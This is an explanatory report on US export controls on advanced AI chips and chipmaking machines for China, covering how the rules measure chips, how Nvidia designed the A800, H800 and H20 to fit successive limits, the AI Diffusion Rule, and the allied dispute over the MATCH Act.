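# AI chip export controls and China's demand for equal access to advanced AI

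## What AI chips are and how export controls work

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend series, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022 the United States, with partial help from allies, has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In 2026 it extended the restrictions to rented computing power. The US government argues that a chip that trains a chatbot can also train a system for designing weapons, attacking networks or surveilling a population. It also argues that sellers cannot know how a chip's work will be used, because Chinese policy deliberately transfers civilian technology to the military. China's government responds that every country has a right to develop and use AI, that these are general-purpose goods with mostly civilian uses, and that the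 United States has stretched the meaning of national security to include holding back a competitor.

Official American documents offer some support for both positions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, states the security case in full in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It names weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance as the dangers, and points to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between commercial research and the defence industry. But a year earlier, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science, technology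 and manufacturing. If keeping that lead is part of security, then even a purely commercial Chinese success is a security loss, which is close to Beijing's complaint.

### What a chip needs to be good at

An AI model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. To train it, a computer runs text through the model, measures the error, adjusts every parameter slightly and repeats the process. Almost all of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers. A graphics processor (GPU) does many thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is why GPUs became the standard hardware for AI.

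A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and would need about 600 years. Ten thousand of them would need 22 days at full speed, but about two months in practice, because chips are idle much of the time. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have generally taken more computation than this. The computation available to train or run models is called "compute", and much of the dispute is about who gets how much of it. Developers can reduce the compute they need through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one.

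Running a finished model takes far less computation per answer than training it, but a popular service still needs many chips because it gives millions of answers at once. This also applies to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download for free, because users still have to pay for the chips to run them.

The processor waits mostly for data from memory and from other chips. A model with 30 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 60 gigabytes, which takes 18 milliseconds at the 3.35 terabytes a second that Nvidia gives for the H100's memory. The arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds. Serving many users in one batch shares each read among them and makes arithmetic speed matter again, but a chip with slow memory is still poorly suited to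 this work, however fast it multiplies. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and mounted right beside the processor so that data arrives fast enough to keep it busy. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years.

A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than one H100 can hold. Training needs several times that much memory to hold intermediate results. Developers therefore split the model across chips, which have to exchange results over links at every step. Nvidia's own link, NVLink, moves 900 gigabytes a second to and from an H100, compared with 128 over the standard connector.

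### The supply chain

Nvidia, in California, designs most of the AI chips in the world's data centres. Its lead now rests partly on its CUDA software, because AI programmers have built their work on it and would find it hard to switch. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the best chip from its American rival AMD was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's best in 16-bit calculations in 2025. Chip designers depend on specialised design software, chiefly from two other American firms, Cadence and Synopsys.

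A factory then prints the design onto silicon with a lithography machine. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. ASML also leads in older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), followed by Nikon and Canon of Japan. Printing is one of hundreds of steps. The machines that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers come mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

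Very few factories can make these chips at the finest scale. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's leading chips, and its competitors outside China are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an "advanced-node" logic chip as one made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with any process whose transistors stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all HBM. TSMC also does most of the packaging, the step that joins processor and memory on a common base.

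Data centres hold thousands of the finished chips, and the largest centres belong to American companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Many owners rent out their chips over the internet, so a company in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia that never enters China. This arrangement is known as remote access.

Export controls on advanced AI chips are feasible because a handful of firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea can together decide whether a country gets the chips. The controls may not last, however. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery at home during the industrial revolution, which failed completely. The parallel is imperfect, since a skilled mechanic could memorize the design of a spinning frame, whereas nobody can do that with an EUV machine and its thousands of suppliers. Britain's failure is still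 a reason not to assume that a delay will be permanent.

### How the rules measure a chip

American export controls start from the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and know-how with possible military uses. Each entry has a number, a technical description, a reason for control and the destinations for which exporters need a licence. The entry for AI chips is 3A090. Its description has to distinguish AI chips from the processors in games consoles, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this mainly with two quantities.

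The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is the speed on the data sheet, and TPP is that speed times the number of bits. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a manufacturer from changing the result by quoting a different precision. For example, a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones has the same TPP at both precisions. If the results differ between precisions, the highest counts. For a chip with several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

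Recent Nvidia chips can skip zeros when half the numbers in a grid are zero in a regular pattern, and the company's data sheets often print the doubled speed this "sparsity" allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts only dense calculation, without the skipping, so using the sparse figure doubles the total processing performance (TPP). For the A100, Nvidia (2021) prints both figures, 312 and 624, and the dense one gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. For the H100, Nvidia's data sheet shows 1,979, with an asterisk for sparsity. Half of that is 989.5, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

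The performance of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, is harder to check. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer, 12150073, could not find an official data sheet and was told to try the sales team. The usual figure of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, appears in trade press articles such as TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. This figure is consistent with the work of Del Sozzo and colleagues, who put Nvidia's B300 at 23.6 times the H20 and 3.54 times the H200. That makes the H200 about 6.7 times the H20, the same ratio as the figures in the table give.

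| Chip | 16-bit speed, dense (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB, SXM version) | 312 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| H100 (SXM version) | 989.5 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 (SXM version) | 989.5 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

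A limit on TPP alone invites an obvious dodge, which is to sell chips just below it and let the customer buy more of them. The second quantity is there to catch these:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. A chip half the size with half the TPP would have the same density, so BIS can control it on density even though its TPP is modest. The area includes only silicon made with the non-planar transistors of modern processes, so a maker can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon made with older processes.

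Neither number measures memory. Nvidia lists the H200 at the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but with three-quarters more memory and over 40 per cent more bandwidth. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's TPP but faster memory. In the 30-billion-parameter example above, with one user, it would produce tokens about a fifth faster than the H100, but it would be far slower for training, where arithmetic speed matters most. BIS put HBM on the control list in December 2024, and in 2026 it added a bandwidth figure to the test for licences.

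### How a licence is decided

The destination determines whether an exporter needs a licence and how hard it is to get. The regulations sort countries into groups, and China is in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo. China has been under one since 1989. Russia, Iran and North Korea are in the same group, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. The rules also take ownership into account, so a data centre in a third country counts as Chinese if its parent company has its headquarters in China.

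BIS decides on licence applications together with other departments, and the regulations set a starting point for each kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to grant the licence. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts. The 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for most destinations outside D:5 that needed a licence. These starting points also affect how many firms apply, because firms seldom apply for licences they expect to be refused. When BIS relaxed one of them in January 2026, it expected about a hundred more applications a year.

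Under that change, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), advanced AI chips for China remain under a presumption of denial unless their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, but the B300 has a TPP of roughly 56,000. A chip within the limits gets case-by-case review if the exporter certifies that the sale meets further conditions. The buyer must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot rent the chips from it, and the sale must not break the separate bans on military users and uses. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from the shipment. The exporter must also show that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale, that production for China will not take factory capacity from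 American buyers, and that China and Macau together will receive no more than half as many units of the product as the United States.

BIS justifies the supply conditions, which have little to do with the Chinese army, with the leadership argument that China's computing capability should not overtake America's.

The relaxation covers only exports from the United States, so applications to ship chips directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in China still face a presumption of denial. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, applicants also have to state the combined TPP of everything they want to ship, which is about 15.8 million for a thousand H100s.

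### Listed companies and foreign-made goods

While the control list restricts goods by product and destination, the Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. Nobody may send them controlled goods without a licence. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty in a case about design software it had sold to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the list in 2015 for its work on supercomputers and related nuclear activities. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes this case and the list's chief weakness, which is that it covers only the organisations it names, so companies can avoid it by reorganising. Huawei, on the list since 2019, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved research teams and chip-design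 capability there. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers.

Both lists would be of limited use if they covered only exports from the United States, since the chips come from Taiwan and the memory from South Korea. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to certain goods made abroad. If TSMC makes an advanced chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, no American company is party to the sale. But TSMC's factory uses American machines and software, so the United States treats the chip as subject to its own rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stresses that this does not apply to everything made with an American tool. There are several such rules, and each covers specific goods in combination with specific destinations, buyers or uses. One from 2020 covers chips for Huawei, and two from October 2022 cover advanced computing goods and supercomputers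 for China. In December 2024 BIS extended the rules to foreign chipmaking machines that merely contain a chip made with American technology, which in principle includes nearly every modern machine.

China objects that this rule imposes American law on other countries' trade, and not all of the governments concerned have controls that match the American ones. Foreign firms mostly comply, because a company that defied the rule would risk losing the American tools and parts it depends on. The rule would not cover a factory that used no American machines, software or components, and China has been working towards such a factory since well before the controls. In 2014, the Congressional Research Service notes, its government set the goal of a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030.

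## The US chip rules of 2022 to 2025 and the chips designed to fit them

Before October 2022, the United States restricted chip sales to China mostly company by company, as it had with Huawei. News emerged on 1 September that year that Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their best AI chips to Chinese customers, and on 7 October BIS issued a rule covering all of China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the new policy a landmark in US-China relations.

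The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) justified the rule by what China was already doing with advanced computing. It wrote that China's armed forces used it to speed up decisions and logistics, and in autonomous systems for radar, jamming and electronic warfare. It also wrote that weapons designers used it for calculations on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that the authorities used AI to track citizens. Part of this justification rested on earlier cases in which BIS had put 28 Chinese organisations of concern on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021, four of them for work with supercomputers that it believed served nuclear explosive activities. But the existing limits on American help for weapons programmes generally applied only if the American involved knew of the forbidden use, and BIS argued that military-civil fusion made such use harder to detect. The new rule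 therefore applied according to the chip instead of the buyer. Exporting any chip above certain limits to China required a licence, usually with a presumption of denial.

Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. American policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors on a "sliding scale", but Sullivan said that for advanced logic and memory chips the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). A sliding scale lets China buy better chips as the American frontier advances, while the new doctrine allows the limit on what China may buy to stay fixed.

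The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not separate the two reasons. In 2023, it answered a public comment on the rule that quoted Sullivan by saying that his speech had previewed the controls, but elsewhere in the same document it denied that they were protective trade measures. In *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, an assessment for the Global Public Policy Institute, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) judge that pursuing technological supremacy is a reasonable way for the United States to protect its security, despite strategic drawbacks. They think it would work best if allies joined voluntarily.

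### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

Chinese military units publish records of many of their purchases, so researchers can test part of the American case for export controls. *Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips. Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel and Microsemi had designed nearly all of the chips. CSET found no public orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies.

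Even if all 97 chips had been A100s, they would have needed about 17 years to complete the 100-billion-parameter training run in the earlier example. The true number of chips may be higher, because the military also awarded nearly 2,000 classified contracts between March and December 2020, according to Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*. The study also could not establish whether the suppliers delivered.

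WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an announcement from a company that gathers data on Chinese firms, describes a larger collection of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, spanning the years before and after the 2022 rule. More than 540 of them name a specific chip model, and The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or the A800, a version of the A100 for China. WireScreen counts records and CSET counted chips, so the difference between their totals is not evidence of growth. The newer records show that military buyers kept requesting American designs after the controls began. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) provides evidence of what the military wants AI for. It examines thousands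 of the military's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 in areas such as command, surveillance and targeting, which match the uses BIS had listed.

None of this shows how much Chinese military power depends on the chips. One commenter on the 2022 rule cited research that China's weapons mostly use older chips made at home. BIS conceded that some weapons may, but maintained that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons need advanced chips. Chinese regulations also encourage the military to buy domestic technology, as The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* points out.

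The known military orders are tiny compared with the purchases of China's internet companies, and they could not by themselves justify a rule that covers every Chinese buyer. The better argument for such a rule is that a narrower one would not work. CSET concluded that the US government had little ability to keep chips from particular users in China, so controls aimed at those users were probably insufficient. If that is right, the US has to either restrict every Chinese buyer or leave the military able to buy chips.

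### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met both of two thresholds. Its speed multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which BIS later named TPP, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so BIS seems to have set the thresholds to cover it. Including link speed made some sense, because a fast chip with slow links should be much less useful for training large models than for work it can do alone.

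The rule restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia needed to get below only one. It kept the chips' computing speed the same and slowed the links between them. The Congressional Research Service puts the link speed of the A800 and the H800, the Chinese version of the H100, at 400 gigabytes a second, two-thirds of the A100's speed and less than half of the H100's.

The slower links mattered less than one might expect from their quoted speeds. Suppose each chip has to send 10 gigabytes to its neighbours at every step of training. The quoted speeds combine traffic in both directions, so at half those speeds an H100 needs about 22 milliseconds and an H800 needs 50. But if the arithmetic for that step takes 60 milliseconds and the chip sends the data at the same time, the H800 loses no time. Overlapping the work this way takes skilled programming, and some training runs allow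 less of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly managed it with a few thousand H800s.

BIS similarly reported in 2023 that some chips outside its limits could train AI models nearly as well as those it had controlled. By then Chinese companies had been able to buy the H800 for months.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

The October 2023 rule removed the link speed test and introduced the performance density test. BIS wrote in reply to one comment that it had kept the link test, but the limits in the same document contain none. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* confirms that the limits apply no matter how well a chip connects to others. Chips on the upper of the two levels need a licence, with a presumption of denial for China. For chips on the lower level, the seller can notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether the sale may go ahead.

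| TPP | Performance density | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. The A100, with a density of about 6.0, is again just above the threshold. The A800 and H800 have the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100, so the new rule covered both.

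Nvidia had samples of a replacement, the H20, within weeks. The H20 uses the same die as the H100 but has much less arithmetic capacity, so its TPP is 2,368 and, according to TweakTown, its performance density is 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100.

The H20 narrowly avoids even the lower level. Its density of 2.9 is well above 1.6, so BIS would have controlled it at a TPP of 2,400, and its TPP is 2,368. That TPP is also well above 1,600, so BIS would have controlled it at a density of 3.2. Nvidia could have gained almost nothing more within these limits. To exceed a TPP of 2,400 without notifying BIS, it would have had to bring the density below 1.6 by spreading the circuits over more than 1,500 square millimetres. The H100 covers a little over 800, which is already about as large as factories can print in one piece.

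| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | controlled | controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | free | controlled |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | controlled | controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | free | controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | free | free |

Once the rule no longer limited link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 full-speed links again. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* lists them at 900 gigabytes a second. The rule did not limit memory bandwidth either, and Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI chips, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast on the H20, that Nvidia had pushed it as far as it would go.

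This made the H20 a poor chip for training and a good one for running finished models. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) puts it more than 20 per cent ahead of the H100 at running language models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives a similar figure and adds that the delay between tokens is 25 per cent shorter than on the H100 when the chip handles few requests at a time.

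The earlier example of a model with 30 billion parameters shows why that last condition matters. The chip reads all 60 gigabytes of the model once for a whole batch of users, then performs about 60 billion operations for each user's next token. The H20 can read the model 67 times a second and the H100 56 times. But the H20 can compute only about 2,500 tokens a second in total, a limit it reaches at around 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users and can reach about 16,500 tokens a second. These figures are theoretical ceilings, and they leave out the stored text of each conversation, which the chip also has to read. Long conversations therefore shift the balance back towards the H20.

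### The 2024 limit on memory

In December 2024, BIS set a bandwidth limit for high-bandwidth memory of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the memory package, so a stack covering 100 square millimetres needs a licence if it delivers more than 200 gigabytes a second. Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find published sizes for the stacks, but they believe the limit generally allows the HBM2 standard, then eight years old, and restricts everything newer.

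The limit applies to memory sold separately. When memory is mounted beside a processor, only the processor's TPP and density count, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with newer memory than a Chinese chipmaker could buy. The rule hurt companies such as Huawei, which need foreign memory for their own AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was open about wanting to hold back China's chip industry. It described China's plan for an "independent and controllable" chip industry as a threat in itself, because such an industry would help China build a world-class military by 2049. BIS also argued, as it had not in 2022, that advanced AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

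Exporters had until 31 December to comply, four weeks after the rule took effect. BIS had written a year earlier that six months' notice of the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts. Huawei stockpiled restricted memory and chip parts before controls took effect, according to *The H20 Problem*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

### Whether a number can keep pace

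BIS moved more slowly than Nvidia each time. It left the 2022 limits in place for a year before replacing them. The H20 appeared in November 2023, but the government did not require a licence for it until April 2025. The delays were partly because exporters need to know in advance what they may sell. Companies complained that the first formula was ambiguous, and BIS worked with its industry advisers on a clearer one. Designers can also use a clear formula to work out exactly how much performance is still allowed.

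The limits still reduced the power of the chips Nvidia could export. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, and Nvidia would not have weakened its own chip that much without the rule. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that under the 2022 limits Nvidia's B300 would have been only 3.54 times as powerful as the best chip it could export, instead of 23.6 times. A fixed limit also becomes stricter over time, because if Nvidia's best chips keep doubling in speed at their recent pace, the gap doubles at the same rate. In this respect, a fixed limit fits Sullivan's doctrine better than any sliding scale could.

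The same effect is a problem for ordinary products, which come to exceed the limit as they improve. By 2023 Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, already had a TPP above 4,800. BIS expected more cases like this, so it wrote the exemption for chips outside data centres and asked for advice on refining it.

A Chinese buyer's disadvantage is also smaller than the gap in computing power suggests. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the B300 provides 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20. A company that can get enough H20s therefore pays about five times as much for the same computing power, plus the cost of housing, connecting and powering many more chips. This is expensive, but a rich company can afford it, and the 2023 limits did not restrict how many chips it could buy. A chip with a TPP just under 1,600 falls outside those limits at any performance density, and ten such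 chips have about the same total TPP as one H100.

The 2022 rule also restricted supplying chips for supercomputers in China, including chips that BIS otherwise permitted. *The H20 Problem* argues that Tencent very likely breached this restriction by installing H20s in a facility used to train a large model, and that DeepSeek's training cluster probably breached it too. If so, the restriction was not stopping companies from building such clusters, perhaps because enforcing it depends on knowing what happens inside Chinese data centres. The difficulty of knowing this had led BIS to control chips by their specifications.

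A numerical limit can therefore restrict whatever it measures while it remains in force. Designers will improve features the limit doesn't cover, as Nvidia did with memory, and buyers can partly compensate by buying more chips. The Biden administration's last chip rule tried to limit quantity as well.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

By 2023 BIS had reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres abroad. In January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union, could receive chips without a licence. BIS presumed it would deny licences for a group that included China,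 Russia and North Korea, and most other countries were in a middle group.

For countries in the middle group, the rule capped the combined computing power of the chips they could import, so they could not get around it by buying a larger number of weaker chips. The general allowance was about 790 million TPP for each country through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance had separate allowances for each company and country.

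The rule also extended export controls to the weights, or trained parameters, of any closed AI model that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about 17 times as many as the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took. Open-weight models were exempt, since anyone can already download them. This was another numerical limit, and developers could stay below it by finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation.

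Allies objected to the ranking. Seventeen EU members, including Poland, were in the middle group although they share a single market with the ten in the top group. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia protested that the rule would control technology already common in gaming computers and weaken American competitiveness. Microsoft, which had large data-centre plans in middle-group countries, warned that governments unsure of their American supply would turn to China. According to an earlier comment on the 2022 rule, the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies. The caps made this problem worse because they restricted countries that Washington had not accused of anything, in order to keep chips and computing power from reaching China.

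Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would formally repeal it later. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The 2023 chip limits and the 2024 memory limit remained in force for China.

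## Chipmaking machines, the allied countries and China's own chips

A chip loses much of its value within a few years as newer ones overtake it, but a chipmaking machine can produce new chips for a decade or more. The limits on Nvidia's sales therefore hold China back only until Chinese factories can make comparable chips, which depends on the machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, arguing that China cannot make its own chips without the tools and probably won't be able to for years. Banning chips while selling machines would also help Chinese competitors such as Huawei, which could take the orders that Nvidia has to refuse.

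The United States cannot control chipmaking machines on its own, because the lithography machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. Huawei has also relied on silicon from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

### How the controls on machines grew

In 2019 ASML was about to ship its first EUV machine to China. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X that opposes new controls, says the machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale under its own rules. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The export licence then lapsed, and the Netherlands has not allowed an EUV sale to China since.

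In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell there. Their governments added their own controls in 2023. Japan began requiring licences in July for 23 types of equipment, including tools for cleaning, coating and etching wafers. The Netherlands began requiring them in September for ASML's better immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water to get finer lines. The United States then claimed authority over two older ASML models, and the Dutch government took over the licensing of both in September 2024.

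Chinese factories could still buy many DUV machines, and they bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Only some of these machines make advanced chips.

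Lithography machines also need maintenance, spare parts and software updates. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to, even if they could no longer sell the same machine there.

Taiwan and South Korea matter mainly for what their factories supply. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's computing capacity, reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through the company Sophgo. In June 2025 Taiwan's government added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. South Korea's role has mostly been to comply with American rules, which cover the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made by Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese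 firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before the American restriction took effect. Samsung and SK Hynix also run memory factories in China that need American permission to import tools.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would close the gaps in the machine controls whether or not the allies agree. Members of both parties introduced it in Congress on 2 April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the early version would have banned sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also have required licences, under a presumption of denial, for equipment, parts and servicing for the factories of five companies: Huawei, the chip manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Their affiliates would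 have been covered automatically, so a company could not escape the controls by reorganising, as Huawei did with Honor.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would press allies to match American export controls on chipmaking machines. Officials would have 90 days to identify the critical machines and factories, while negotiating with the countries that make the machines. If an ally had not adopted controls with "the same practical effect" within 240 days, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's exports, either by claiming authority over the machines or by restricting the American components inside them. The department could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, and could lift its controls if the ally later adopted matching ones. The Senate's version gives allies 150 days instead of 240.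 ChinaTalk's main point about the bill is that a future president could not relax the controls alone, although the House text would expire after five years.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act is now likely to become law. An earlier version would have banned allied companies from servicing restricted machines, but the negotiators softened that provision to allow servicing with American permission.

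The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, objected to the bill during a visit to Beijing on 25 November. "We don't want unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect," he said, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026), adding that the Netherlands would make its own decisions on export controls. He was objecting to American authority over Dutch exports, not defending unrestricted sales to China, with which the Netherlands had its own dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia. The next day the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill also went too far because it covered technology that cannot make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* reported on 4 December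 that the softer terms on servicing had not changed the government's position. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*.

Sjoerdsma's complaint about breadth is hard to address, because the same immersion machine can print chips for cars or, with repeated exposures, for AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. A rule covering only advanced factories would not restrict this trade, but officials would have to know where each machine ended up. BIS had the same difficulty with military buyers of chips in 2022 and also chose to restrict the whole country.

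Opponents also argue that the bill would backfire. China accounted for 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and such sales help pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead. If ASML had to abandon its machines in China, a local company could hire ASML's staff there and take the machines apart. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor, replied in IO+ that Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and push ASML out anyway. If he is right, ASML will eventually lose its Chinese revenue whatever Congress does, and the dispute is over how long that takes and how much China learns in the meantime.

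### Printing fine circuits without EUV

The width of the finest lines a lithography machine can print depends on its light and its lens. For a dense pattern of equal lines and gaps, the width of a line is

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so the narrowest lines they can print in one exposure are about 36 nanometres wide. Standard EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have an aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nanometres. A "7-nanometre" process (the name no longer describes any real dimension) needs some wires about 20 nanometres wide, which EUV can print in one exposure but DUV cannot.

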